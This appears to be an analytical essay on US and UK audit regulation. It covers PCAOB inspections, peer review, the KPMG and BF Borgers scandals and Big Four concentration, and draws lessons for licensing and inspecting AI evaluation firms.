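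In May 2026 the AICPA warned peer reviewers, the CPAs who check other firms' work, about firms whose SOC 2 reports, risk assessments and tests were the same for every client. Such work does not meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). A reviewer who reads only one file will often miss the copying, because a copied report can look sensible by itself. When there are warning signs, the AICPA now suggests that reviewers compare about five reports signed by different partners.

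A licensed CPA can still sign a report without doing the work, and many clients will not object because they need the report mainly to satisfy a contract. To catch this, an overseer of AI evaluators could borrow the AICPA's method and compare each firm's reports on different models.

### Study hours for AI evaluators

For AI evaluators, the equivalent of study hours would be a required degree, an approved course or a minimum number of years in the job. All of these count time spent, and what people learn in this field goes out of date quickly. Someone who began a two-year course in 2023 might have learned mainly how to test chatbots while developers were moving on to agents. Not specifying what must be studied, as most states did for accountants, would avoid writing outdated methods into law, but then the hours would guarantee very little.

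An extra year would probably also drive away more good people than it did in accounting. Anyone who can evaluate a frontier model well can usually get a highly paid job with a developer, and would have to give up a year of that pay to qualify.

Supervised work, as in the new CPA route, would at least teach current methods. But only a few evaluation organisations are experienced, and they would decide how many newcomers could train. The AICPA's proposal for the new route also had an existing CPA vouch for each candidate's competence, which gives members of the trade another way to limit entry.

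A short practical exam using models with planted faults would suit evaluators better than an extra year of study. It would take days, and candidates could repeat it annually as methods change.

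## Inspection of licensed audit firms in the United States

Passing the CPA exam does not show how carefully someone will audit a company twenty years later. Until 2002, American accountants mostly checked the quality of each other's audits. They lost that privilege after the energy company Enron, which had overstated its profits for years, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which employed thousands of licensed accountants, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $52 million, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

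Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after an even larger fraud emerged at the telephone company WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" for AI on the PCAOB.

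Registration with the board works like a licence, because the board can refuse or revoke it and a firm without it may not audit a listed company. Clients still choose and pay the firms that audit them, but the act limited some of the pressure this puts on auditors. According to EY (2017), one of the four largest audit firms, auditors may no longer sell certain other services to companies they audit, and the partner in charge has to hand over to someone else after five years.

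### When audit firms reviewed each other

From the late 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) ran a peer review programme for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years, each firm had another accounting firm examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The firm under review usually chose and paid the reviewer. Large firms that might one day review each other had little reason to be harsh. In the weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a review of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report.

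A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, supervised the programme. When the board set out in 2000 to examine whether the largest firms were obeying the independence rules, the part of the AICPA that funded it refused to pay.

Peer reviews still contained useful information. Lennox and Pittman found that the PCAOB relied on them to decide which weaker firms to inspect first. In *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010), they also examined changes in audit firms' market shares after 483 of the board's early inspection reports, and clients did not seem to treat these reports as a sign of quality. Peer reviews became narrower once the board took over part of their job, and clients learned less from them. They had been informative mainly because they included material that the board's inspectors keep private. Lennox and Pittman concluded that outsiders knew less about the quality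 of audit firms than they had before the board's inspections began.

This finding is about what clients learn, but an early draft of the same paper concluded that inspections did lead auditors to improve their work. Market share is also an ambiguous measure, because a client that stays with an auditor after a bad report may consider the report uninformative or may be happy with an undemanding auditor.

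Public inspection removed the worst conflicts of interest. An audit firm cannot choose its inspector or cut off the board's funding, which comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

### How an inspection works

Under the U.S. Code, the PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) reports over 1,600 registered firms. In 2024, PCAOB staff inspected more than 230 of them and reviewed over 900 audits.

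Inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the firm has no say in the choice. Within each audit, they concentrate on the most complex areas and those where auditors have often gone wrong before. According to the PCAOB, they then read the work papers, which are the auditors' record of what they tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. If something appears to be missing, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and, if still unsatisfied, describe the problem on a form. The firm can reply to the form, contest the draft report and finally ask the SEC to review the board's findings.

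In the most serious kind of deficiency, the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". For example, if a retailer reports $400 million of goods in its warehouses and the auditor relies on the retailer's own spreadsheet without checking it, that could count as a deficiency even if all the goods are there. An auditor who made every required check but was fooled by a clever fraud might have no deficiency.

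| Part of the report | What it covers | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits with too little evidence for the auditor's opinion | Yes, with a letter in place of the client's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of the board's standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence | Yes |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's own system of quality control | Only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months |

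The 12-month rule gives firms a strong reason to fix quality control problems, and the board does enforce it. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published previously withheld parts of two old reports because such problems had not been fixed in time. But a company choosing an auditor during those 12 months cannot find out about the problems, and it never will if the firm fixes them in time. Even so, the board publishes much more than the NCSC, which keeps its scores for CHECK firms private, or the PCI council, which marks a firm in red without giving the reason.

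Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the client has published. They do not repeat the audit and have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit firms' industry body, the Center for Audit Quality, stresses that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The industry has an interest in making deficiencies look minor, but the PCAOB similarly warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong.

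An inspector of AI evaluators could work in much the same way, reading prompts, transcripts and scoring notes to see whether they support the published conclusion. The inspector would not need access to the model to notice that an evaluator had reported its time horizon without checking for cheating. Finding a danger that the evaluator never tested for would require a second evaluation.

### Whether inspection improves audits

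Every American firm that audits listed companies is open to inspection, so researchers have no uninspected American firms for comparison. Foreign firms are more useful for this because many have clients on American stock markets, but some governments have kept inspectors out. Chinese authorities began to obstruct inspectors in 2007, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, though the board has since inspected firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

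Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike before the board existed, and the difference appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. More frequent warnings are not necessarily better, but the reduced signs of manipulation suggest that these auditors were doing more than protecting themselves.

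The benefits of inspection seem to extend beyond the audits that inspectors read. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied foreign companies that American regulators do not oversee but whose auditors the board had inspected. The companies' financial reporting improved after the inspection.

Foreign clients also appear to pay attention to the results. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share* describes research by Aobdia and Shroff, who found that inspected foreign auditors increased their market share by 3.5% to 6.4%, while those that received heavy criticism gained none. This differs from what Lennox and Pittman found, perhaps because clients learn more from the inspection of a little-known foreign firm than from that of a famous American one.

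The best evidence on American firms comes from *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015). Auditors of larger listed companies must give an opinion on the company's internal controls, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also make it. An adverse opinion means the controls have a serious weakness. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look more closely at audits of internal controls because it suspected auditors were missing problems.

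DeFond and Lennox studied 13,933 audit opinions on companies' internal controls from 2010 to 2013. They tested whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had found fault with a larger share of their work on controls. They compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a mild inspection report (at the 10th percentile of criticism) and 5.2% after a severe one (at the 90th).

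The companies that received more adverse opinions included those that later had to correct their accounts, and so deserved them. This is evidence that firms were not issuing adverse opinions simply to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that auditors were doing more work, although the rise was statistically clear only for firms the board inspects every year.

The same data show that inspectors still had much to fix. Among the four largest firms' clients whose accounts later proved materially wrong, the share that had received an adverse opinion on their controls rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 9.0% in 2013, so more than nine in ten had still received a clean opinion. Auditors had done better in 2005, when the share was 19.9%.

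The published version (2017) acknowledges that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits. On balance, the case for inspection is still stronger than the case for the 150-hour rule, which nobody has shown to improve quality, or for CREST's exams, whose effect on quality nobody seems to have studied.

How inspectors choose which audits to examine also affects what inspections achieve. Audit firms run internal inspections, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that staff can often predict which audits their firm will examine and put extra work into those. They return to their old level of effort after a good rating, but work harder on that client's later audits after a bad one. An AI evaluator who knew which evaluation an inspector would read could easily put extra work into it too.

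### Reading the deficiency rate

The usual measure of inspection results is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. The 2023 figures below come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Most later figures come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, but those for BDO and Grant Thornton come from Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

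| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| US firms inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

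The simplest explanation for the falling rates is that audits improved. EY, whose rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The board's staff had attributed the smaller fall in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* points out that the largest firms' rates also fell during the 2010s, though slowly, before rising again in the 2020s.

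A change in which audits are inspected could produce the same fall. Suppose large firms have a deficiency rate of 20% and small firms 50%. If inspectors read 50 audits from each group, the overall rate is 35%. If they read 80 from large firms and 20 from small ones, it is 26%, with no change in the quality of any firm's work. In 2025, the six largest US firms accounted for about 40% of the audits inspected, almost the same as the year before, so this particular shift did not happen. But inspectors may have picked audits of less risky clients within each group, and the firms in each group also change. For example, the annually inspected firms in 2023 included BF Borgers, which the SEC shut down the following year.

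Inspections may also have become easier. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the 2025 results for the four largest firms are implausibly good. Their combined deficiency rate was 8%, but it would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, if the trend of earlier years had continued. If the true rate had stayed the same, a fall this large would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. The board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating them all on the same day a year earlier. This could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed.

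The post presents this as speculation, and some of the figures fit it poorly. Rates also fell sharply at smaller American firms, which have much less political influence. Inspectors still found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said it was still working out what had caused the improvement.

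A deficiency rate can rise while audits improve. Between 2010 and 2013, the average share of inspected audits with internal-control deficiencies at the four largest firms rose from 3.8% to 32.7%. DeFond and Lennox attribute the rise to inspectors looking harder, and auditors became more likely to report weak controls in those years. To distinguish between the explanations for 2025, the board could have experienced inspectors regrade a mixed set of files from 2024 and 2025, with the dates and earlier findings removed.

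For AI evaluators, the rate would be even harder to interpret because an overseer would have fewer evaluations to inspect. The board inspected 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025. If an AI evaluation firm did one in five evaluations badly and an overseer inspected ten a year, the overseer would find no bad ones about 11% of the time and four or more about 12% of the time. A published ranking based on such small samples would mostly reflect luck.

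### Stolen plans and shared answers

In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee later leaked the plans for 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff used the information to review finished audits and improve the papers before the inspectors arrived.

In the same period, KPMG auditors were sharing answers to the firm's internal training exams. Some changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. Similar cheating was later discovered at KPMG's firm in the Netherlands and at EY in the United States, where staff had shared answers to exams including the ethics exam for CPAs.

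| Case | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG's use of leaked inspection plans | A partner who had received a warning of an inspection reported it in 2017, and KPMG told the authorities | The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, which also covered its exam cheating, and prosecutors charged six people |
| Exam cheating at EY | An employee reported it to the firm in 2019 | The SEC fined EY $100 million in 2022 |
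| Exam cheating at KPMG Netherlands | A whistleblower reported it in 2022 | The PCAOB fined the firm $25 million in 2024 and barred its former head of audit for life |

In all three cases, an insider provided the decisive information. Inspectors could hardly have learned from the work papers that someone had used a stolen list to improve them. People who work for an AI evaluator will also know about misconduct long before an official does, so an overseer needs to give them a safe way to report it.

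Two of the firms also misled the authorities. Soon after KPMG's settlement, the SEC asked EY whether it had similar problems. EY implied that it had none, although it had just received the employee's report, and it did not correct its reply even after its own investigation confirmed the cheating. The Dutch firm told the board that it had not known of any cheating before the whistleblower came forward, although some of its leaders had taken part in it.

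The fines were small for firms of this size. EY's was well under 1% of a year's revenue in the United States. The lifetime ban on the Dutch partner may have worried other partners more, because a firm that can absorb a fine still cannot restore a partner's career.

### The sham audits at BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, had hundreds of listed clients, including Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC accused the firm and its owner of a massive fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff had copied work papers from earlier audits of a client, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that had never taken place. The firm paid $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies.

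The SEC's investigators exposed the fraud, though its public account does not seem to explain what first led them to the firm. BF Borgers was licensed and registered, and had so many clients that the PCAOB inspected it every year, but it still issued sham audits for two and a half years.

As with copied SOC 2 reports, an inspector who reads a single file will probably miss this kind of fraud. Comparing a firm's work for different clients, as the AICPA advises for SOC 2, might also miss it. An inspector would be more likely to catch it by comparing this year's file with last year's for the same client. An AI evaluator could similarly take last year's report on a developer's model and change the model's name, so an overseer should check for copying both between clients and from year to year.

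Closing the firm forced its clients to find a new auditor at short notice, and many had to have old accounts audited again. The SEC could close a firm of that size, but it would find it much harder to close one of the four firms that audit most of the stock market.

### Attempts to abolish the board

In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to declare the whole board unconstitutional, but it let the SEC dismiss board members at will. For years this mattered little to the firms. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the clause.

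The SEC changed the board anyway. It forced out the chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 and has replaced all but one of the members who served with her. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the board's budget, about 5% to its staff and roughly half to its members' pay. The total fees that companies and brokers pay to fund the board fell by 18.4%, to $306 million. In August 2026 the board announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

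Enforcement dropped quickly. The board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed audit cases in the months before Williams left and five in the rest of the year. Some of that gap may exist only because the acting chair was waiting for successors, who took office in February 2026.

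The new board is still pursuing enforcement. In November 2026 it moved to revoke the registration of 97 firms, the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). A mass revocation can include inactive firms as well as bad ones, so the number alone is weak evidence of how strict the board has become. Later that month the board set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

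Logothetis calls reforming inspections the board's "No. 1 priority". Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which might let inspectors read more audits. Firms know where their weak work is, but the plan would also give them some influence over what inspectors look at, and the KPMG case showed how much a firm can gain from knowing in advance what will be inspected.

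A firm that dislikes an inspection finding now has more reason to fight it. CLS Blue Sky Blog quotes a law firm's advice that "there has never been a better time" to challenge one successfully. The law keeps draft reports confidential, so if the board or the SEC drops a finding, the public never learns of it. A law on AI evaluators could fix this by requiring the overseer to publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many remained in the final reports.

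## The Big Four and concentration in the audit market

Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit nearly all the largest listed companies in the United States and Britain. If one of them closed, hundreds of very large companies would have to choose among the other three. The history of the Big Four supports only a small part of the argument that requiring auditors to be licensed caused this concentration.

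### How eight firms became four

In the 1980s, eight firms were considered able to audit a large multinational company, according to *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003), a report by GAO, which conducts investigations for Congress. Three mergers and the collapse of one firm then reduced the number to four.

| Year | Event | Large firms left |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young formed Ernst & Young, now EY | 7 |
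| 1989 | Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross formed Deloitte & Touche | 6 |
| 1998 | Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand formed PwC | 5 |
| 2002 | Arthur Andersen collapsed | 4 |

The firms merged largely to keep up with their clients. A manufacturer with plants in 30 countries wants an auditor that can check its accounts in all 30. A bigger firm can also spread the cost of offices, training and industry specialists over more audits. Licensing does not explain the timing of the mergers, because states had been examining CPAs for decades before 1989, and eight large firms had coexisted under those laws.

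Licensing mattered more in Andersen's collapse. In March 2002 prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Clients began leaving at once, and a jury convicted the firm in June. The fine was only $500,000, but the SEC does not let convicted felons audit listed companies, so Andersen stopped doing so by the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had defined the crime too loosely for the jury, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The SEC's rule made the conviction fatal to Andersen, though the loss of clients might have ruined it anyway.

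The PCAOB cannot have caused the fall from eight firms to four, because it began inspecting auditors only in 2003. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (July 2003) reported that the four already audited over 78% of American public companies, and that these clients accounted for 99% of public company sales.

Regulation may still help keep challengers out. Accounting Today (2003) reported that the main barriers GAO found were smaller firms' lack of staff, technical expertise and global reach. Most state licensing laws add another barrier by requiring CPAs to own a majority of any audit firm, so a challenger cannot sell a controlling stake to investors to pay for offices abroad. Private equity funds have recently got around this by buying a firm's tax and consulting business and leaving the audits to a separate CPA-owned firm.

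Licensing therefore explains none of the three mergers, but it does explain part of Andersen's collapse and a modest part of why it has been hard to replace the firms that disappeared. Most of the concentration at the top of the market comes from the size of the clients.

### Clients, fees and the concentration index

The Big Four's share of the audit market depends heavily on which companies one includes and whether one counts clients or fees. The American figures below come from Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* and *Audit fee trends 2026* (both 2026) and Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* The British figures are for 2024 and come from *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator.

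| Companies audited | Big Four's share of clients | Big Four's share of audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| The largest American listed companies ("large accelerated filers") | About 90% | – |
| All companies registered with the SEC | About 50% | 69% |
| The FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies on the London market | 87% | 98% |
| All British "public interest entities" (listed companies, banks and insurers) | 60% | 91% |

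Audit firms outside the Big Four raised their share of Britain's public interest audits from 22% to 40% between 2020 and 2024, but still earned only about a tenth of the fees. The Big Four have kept the biggest contracts, and ten companies pay 31% of all audit fees in the FTSE 350.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market:

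index = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + … + (share of the last firm)²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so four firms with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 5,200. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

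Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* gives recent numbers for the FTSE 100, the largest British companies. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 of them, EY audited 22, and mid-sized firms audited the other three. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is therefore about 2,360, close to the 2,500 for a market split equally among four firms.

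The index can overstate a client's choice of auditors. In 2008 GAO surveyed 600 public companies, and 82% of the large ones said they could choose from three auditors at most, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO says four accounting firms is enough* (2008). Independence rules are one reason. For example, if Deloitte audits a bank that buys computer systems from EY and tax planning from KPMG, and the rules bar an auditor from selling those services to its client, the bank can switch quickly only to PwC.

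Specialisation would have a similar effect among AI evaluators. Ten equal firms would have a low concentration index of 1,000, but if only two of them could test a model's knowledge of pathogens, the index for that work would be 5,000. The FRONTIER Act, an American proposal to license evaluators, would require reports on the market for their services. Those reports would be more useful if they gave a separate figure for each kind of test.

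### The small auditors that left

Regulation had a much clearer effect on small audit firms. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients each left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX).

The firms that left were worse, on average, than the small firms that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided the AICPA's peer reviews or broken the PCAOB's rules, and they had received harsher reports from reviewers and inspectors. Their former clients became more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox take this as a sign that the new auditors were stricter. They conclude that the PCAOB's inspections improved audits by giving poor auditors a reason to leave.

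Average audit quality can rise when weak auditors leave the market, even if the remaining ones don't improve. Suppose a region has ten small auditors with equal numbers of clients. Six each catch half of their clients' serious errors and four each catch a fifth, so the average detection rate is 38%. If the weaker four leave and their clients move to the other six, the average rises to 50%. But clients now have six firms to choose from instead of ten, and those firms may charge more. A company that cannot afford them may have to leave the stock market.

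The evidence that the new auditors were better has some weaknesses. An auditor who takes over an unfamiliar client may issue a warning out of caution, and has even more reason to if the previous auditor had a bad record. It is also hard to attribute the departures to inspections alone. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*, by Fargher, Jiang and Yu, dates the departures to 2002 through 2004, so some firms left before inspections had begun. Those firms may have wanted to avoid future inspections, or just the cost of registering and following the new rules. Even so, firms that had avoided the old peer reviews were prominent among those leaving, as one would expect if scrutiny was driving them out.

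These departures did little to strengthen the Big Four's hold on large companies, because the small firms had never competed for them. Losing the small firms would also barely change the concentration index, since 600 firms with a hundredth of one per cent of the market each would together contribute only 0.06 points. An overseer who tracked AI evaluators with this index alone could miss the disappearance of nearly every small non-profit among them.

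A government that requires accreditation should not assume that the evaluators who leave are the bad ones. DeFond and Lennox could judge the quality of departing auditors from peer reviews and inspection reports. No such record exists for AI evaluators, and a good three-person group may leave because it cannot spare anyone to do the paperwork. A government could start with registration and a few rounds of proficiency tests, so that it knows whom each requirement would exclude before deciding which to make compulsory.

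### What concentration does to fees and quality

GAO concluded in 2008 that concentration posed no immediate threat to competition on fees. But about 60% of the large companies it surveyed considered competition insufficient. Most small companies were satisfied with their choice of auditors.

Audit fees paid by companies registered with the SEC have since reached a record $18.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen. Growing concentration cannot explain the increase, because the Big Four's share had stayed close to 70% for two decades. Nor can it explain why the average fee for a public interest audit in Britain rose by 27% in 2023, when the Big Four's share of the work was falling. Wages, new audit requirements and changes in which companies are on the market are more likely causes. But the four firms could have been overcharging by the same proportion throughout, which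 a comparison between years would not reveal.

One way to estimate the effect is to calculate what clients would lose if there were only three large firms. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) used American companies' choices of auditor to estimate how much each company valued each firm. Suppose a company would pay up to $5 million a year for its favourite auditor, which charges $4 million. The company gains $1 million. If that auditor disappears and the next best choice offers a gain of only $0.4 million, the company loses $0.6 million a year, even if no firm raises its price.

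Gerakos and Syverson added up such losses and estimated that the exit of one Big Four firm would cost clients between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year. Weaker competition among the remaining three could raise fees by another $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion. The combined total is roughly 14% to 21% of the $11 billion that American public companies paid for audits in 2010.

The estimate covers losses to clients but not the effects on investors who rely on the audits. This matters when clients pay for their own audits. If a company prefers its auditor because the auditor is lenient, the estimate counts losing that auditor as a harm, even though investors would be better off.

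In *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (2013), Francis, Michas and Seavey compared 42 countries. The reported profits of Big Four clients looked more reliable in countries where the four firms together had a larger share of the market, but less reliable where one or two of the four dominated the others. This suggests that four evenly matched firms are safer than a market dominated by one or two, though it doesn't prove that dominance harms audits, because countries differ in many other ways.

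Research by Ciconte, described in Going Concern, found that less competition does not necessarily make audits worse. Ciconte accepts that many large companies have no realistic choice outside the Big Four, because serving them requires heavy investment in technology and skills.

DeAngelo's definition of quality helps explain why the results are mixed. An audit firm with few rivals has less reason to look hard for errors. But its clients also have fewer places to go if they dislike what it finds, so it can report errors with less fear of losing them. A shortage of AI evaluators could protect them in the same way, as long as the law required developers to hire one. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes every available evaluator can choose not to hire any.

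### The KPMG settlement

In August 2005, three months after the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, American prosecutors had to decide whether to indict KPMG. The firm admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. Its schemes produced more than $11 billion in false losses that clients could deduct from their income, and earned the firm at least $115 million in fees.

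The admission would have made a conviction easy. But according to Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case*, a guilty verdict would have barred KPMG from working for any public company. That would have reduced the Big Four to three. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiracy and agreed to drop the charge at the end of 2006 if KPMG met their conditions. The firm paid $456 million, accepted an independent monitor and closed its tax practice for rich individuals. The government also charged nine people, including six former partners and the former deputy chairman, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005).

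In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* (2005), Gonzales gave as the reason that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy". Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005) reported that prosecutors wanted to avoid repeating the loss of thousands of jobs at Andersen.

KPMG's penalty was substantial, at about four times what the firm had earned from the schemes. Prosecutors also settle with companies that have plenty of competitors, so they might have spared KPMG even in a less concentrated market. But the remaining large firms could see that the government was reluctant to use the one penalty they could not survive. Punishing individuals instead proved difficult. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying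 the defendants' legal fees.

Regulators can impose penalties harsher than a fine but short of closing a firm. The German payments company Wirecard turned out to have invented much of its cash. In 2023, the German audit regulator barred Wirecard's auditor, EY, from taking on new public interest clients for two years. EY's existing clients did not have to look for another auditor.

There are so few experienced AI evaluators that an overseer might be in the prosecutors' position from its first day. Accrediting evaluators for specific activities would help, because the overseer could withdraw an evaluator's approval for cyber tests if it did them carelessly and still let it run biological tests. That works only if another evaluator can do the cyber tests, so the overseer benefits from having at least one spare evaluator in each specialty before it needs to punish anyone.

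### Rotation and shared audits

Governments have tried to reduce the Big Four's dominance by making companies change auditors. Since 2016 the European Union has required public interest entities to replace their audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company invites rival bids, and longer if it uses two auditors at once. Britain, then a member, adopted the 20-year limit. Its competition authority had also told FTSE 350 companies to invite bids at least every ten years.

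The early results were poor. Grant Thornton, one of the largest British firms outside the Big Four, had six FTSE 350 clients in both 2013 and 2016. BDO, another of these firms, went from eight to five over the same period. In 2018 Grant Thornton said it would stop competing for large audits. *Four-ever?*, a paper by the economics consultancy Oxera, concluded that neither the European nor the British measures had attracted more competition from outside the Big Four.

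Smaller firms have since raised their share of FTSE 350 audits, from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024. Rotation does not seem to be the main reason, at least recently. All 29 companies in the index that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another, and no company left the Big Four for a smaller firm in 2023 either.

Compulsory rotation forces clients to change auditors but does not increase the number of firms they can choose from. It is also meant to stop auditors from becoming too comfortable with a client, and market share figures do not measure whether it succeeds. Gerakos and Syverson estimated that compulsory rotation every ten years would cost American clients $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year, twice as much as losing a Big Four firm. Rotation every four years would cost $4.3 billion to $5.5 billion.

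A more direct remedy is to give smaller firms part of the work. In a joint audit, which France has long required of many large companies, two firms sign one opinion and are both responsible for all of it. In a shared audit, a smaller firm audits some of the client's subsidiaries and a larger one remains responsible for the opinion on the whole group. The smaller firm gains experience, and the client gets to know a possible replacement for the larger one.

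Britain's competition authority proposed compulsory joint audits in 2019, after the collapse of Carillion, a construction company whose auditors had approved its accounts. The government preferred "managed shared audit", which would have required large companies to give a smaller firm a meaningful part of the work. Neither proposal became law. Hinks writes in *Government reneges on audit reform*, an article in the magazine of an accountants' professional body, that shared audit has "long since faded from discussion".

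The rest of the reform has stalled too. In January 2026 the business minister Blair McDougall told a parliamentary committee that the government would not even consult on it. The reasons McDougall (2026) gave were that some of the measures would raise companies' costs, audits had improved since Carillion, and Parliament was short of time. VinciWorks' *The King's Speech 2026 and compliance* (2026) lists the audit bill among those missing from the government's programme that May. McDougall still intends to give the FRC a proper basis in law when Parliament has time.

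Until then the FRC has no specific powers to promote competition. It also relies on voluntary payments from companies and audit firms for nearly 40% of its income, according to Gill in *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting Governance Authority*. A regulator that must ask for part of its budget is more exposed to capture than the PCAOB, which collects a compulsory fee. John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government in 2018, later said the FRC faced large vested interests and had to work "through persuasion rather than through power".

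The FRC is trying to give smaller firms time to grow by easing their regulation. Those that agree to invest in their quality systems may face fewer formal inspections in 2026 and 2027. But the FRC says smaller firms' audits are worse on average than the largest firms', so it may be reducing inspections where they would find the most problems. Grant Thornton, by contrast, called for tougher regulation in July 2026, while trying to return to the large audits it had abandoned after a series of fines, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation as it tries to win top-tier audits* (2026).

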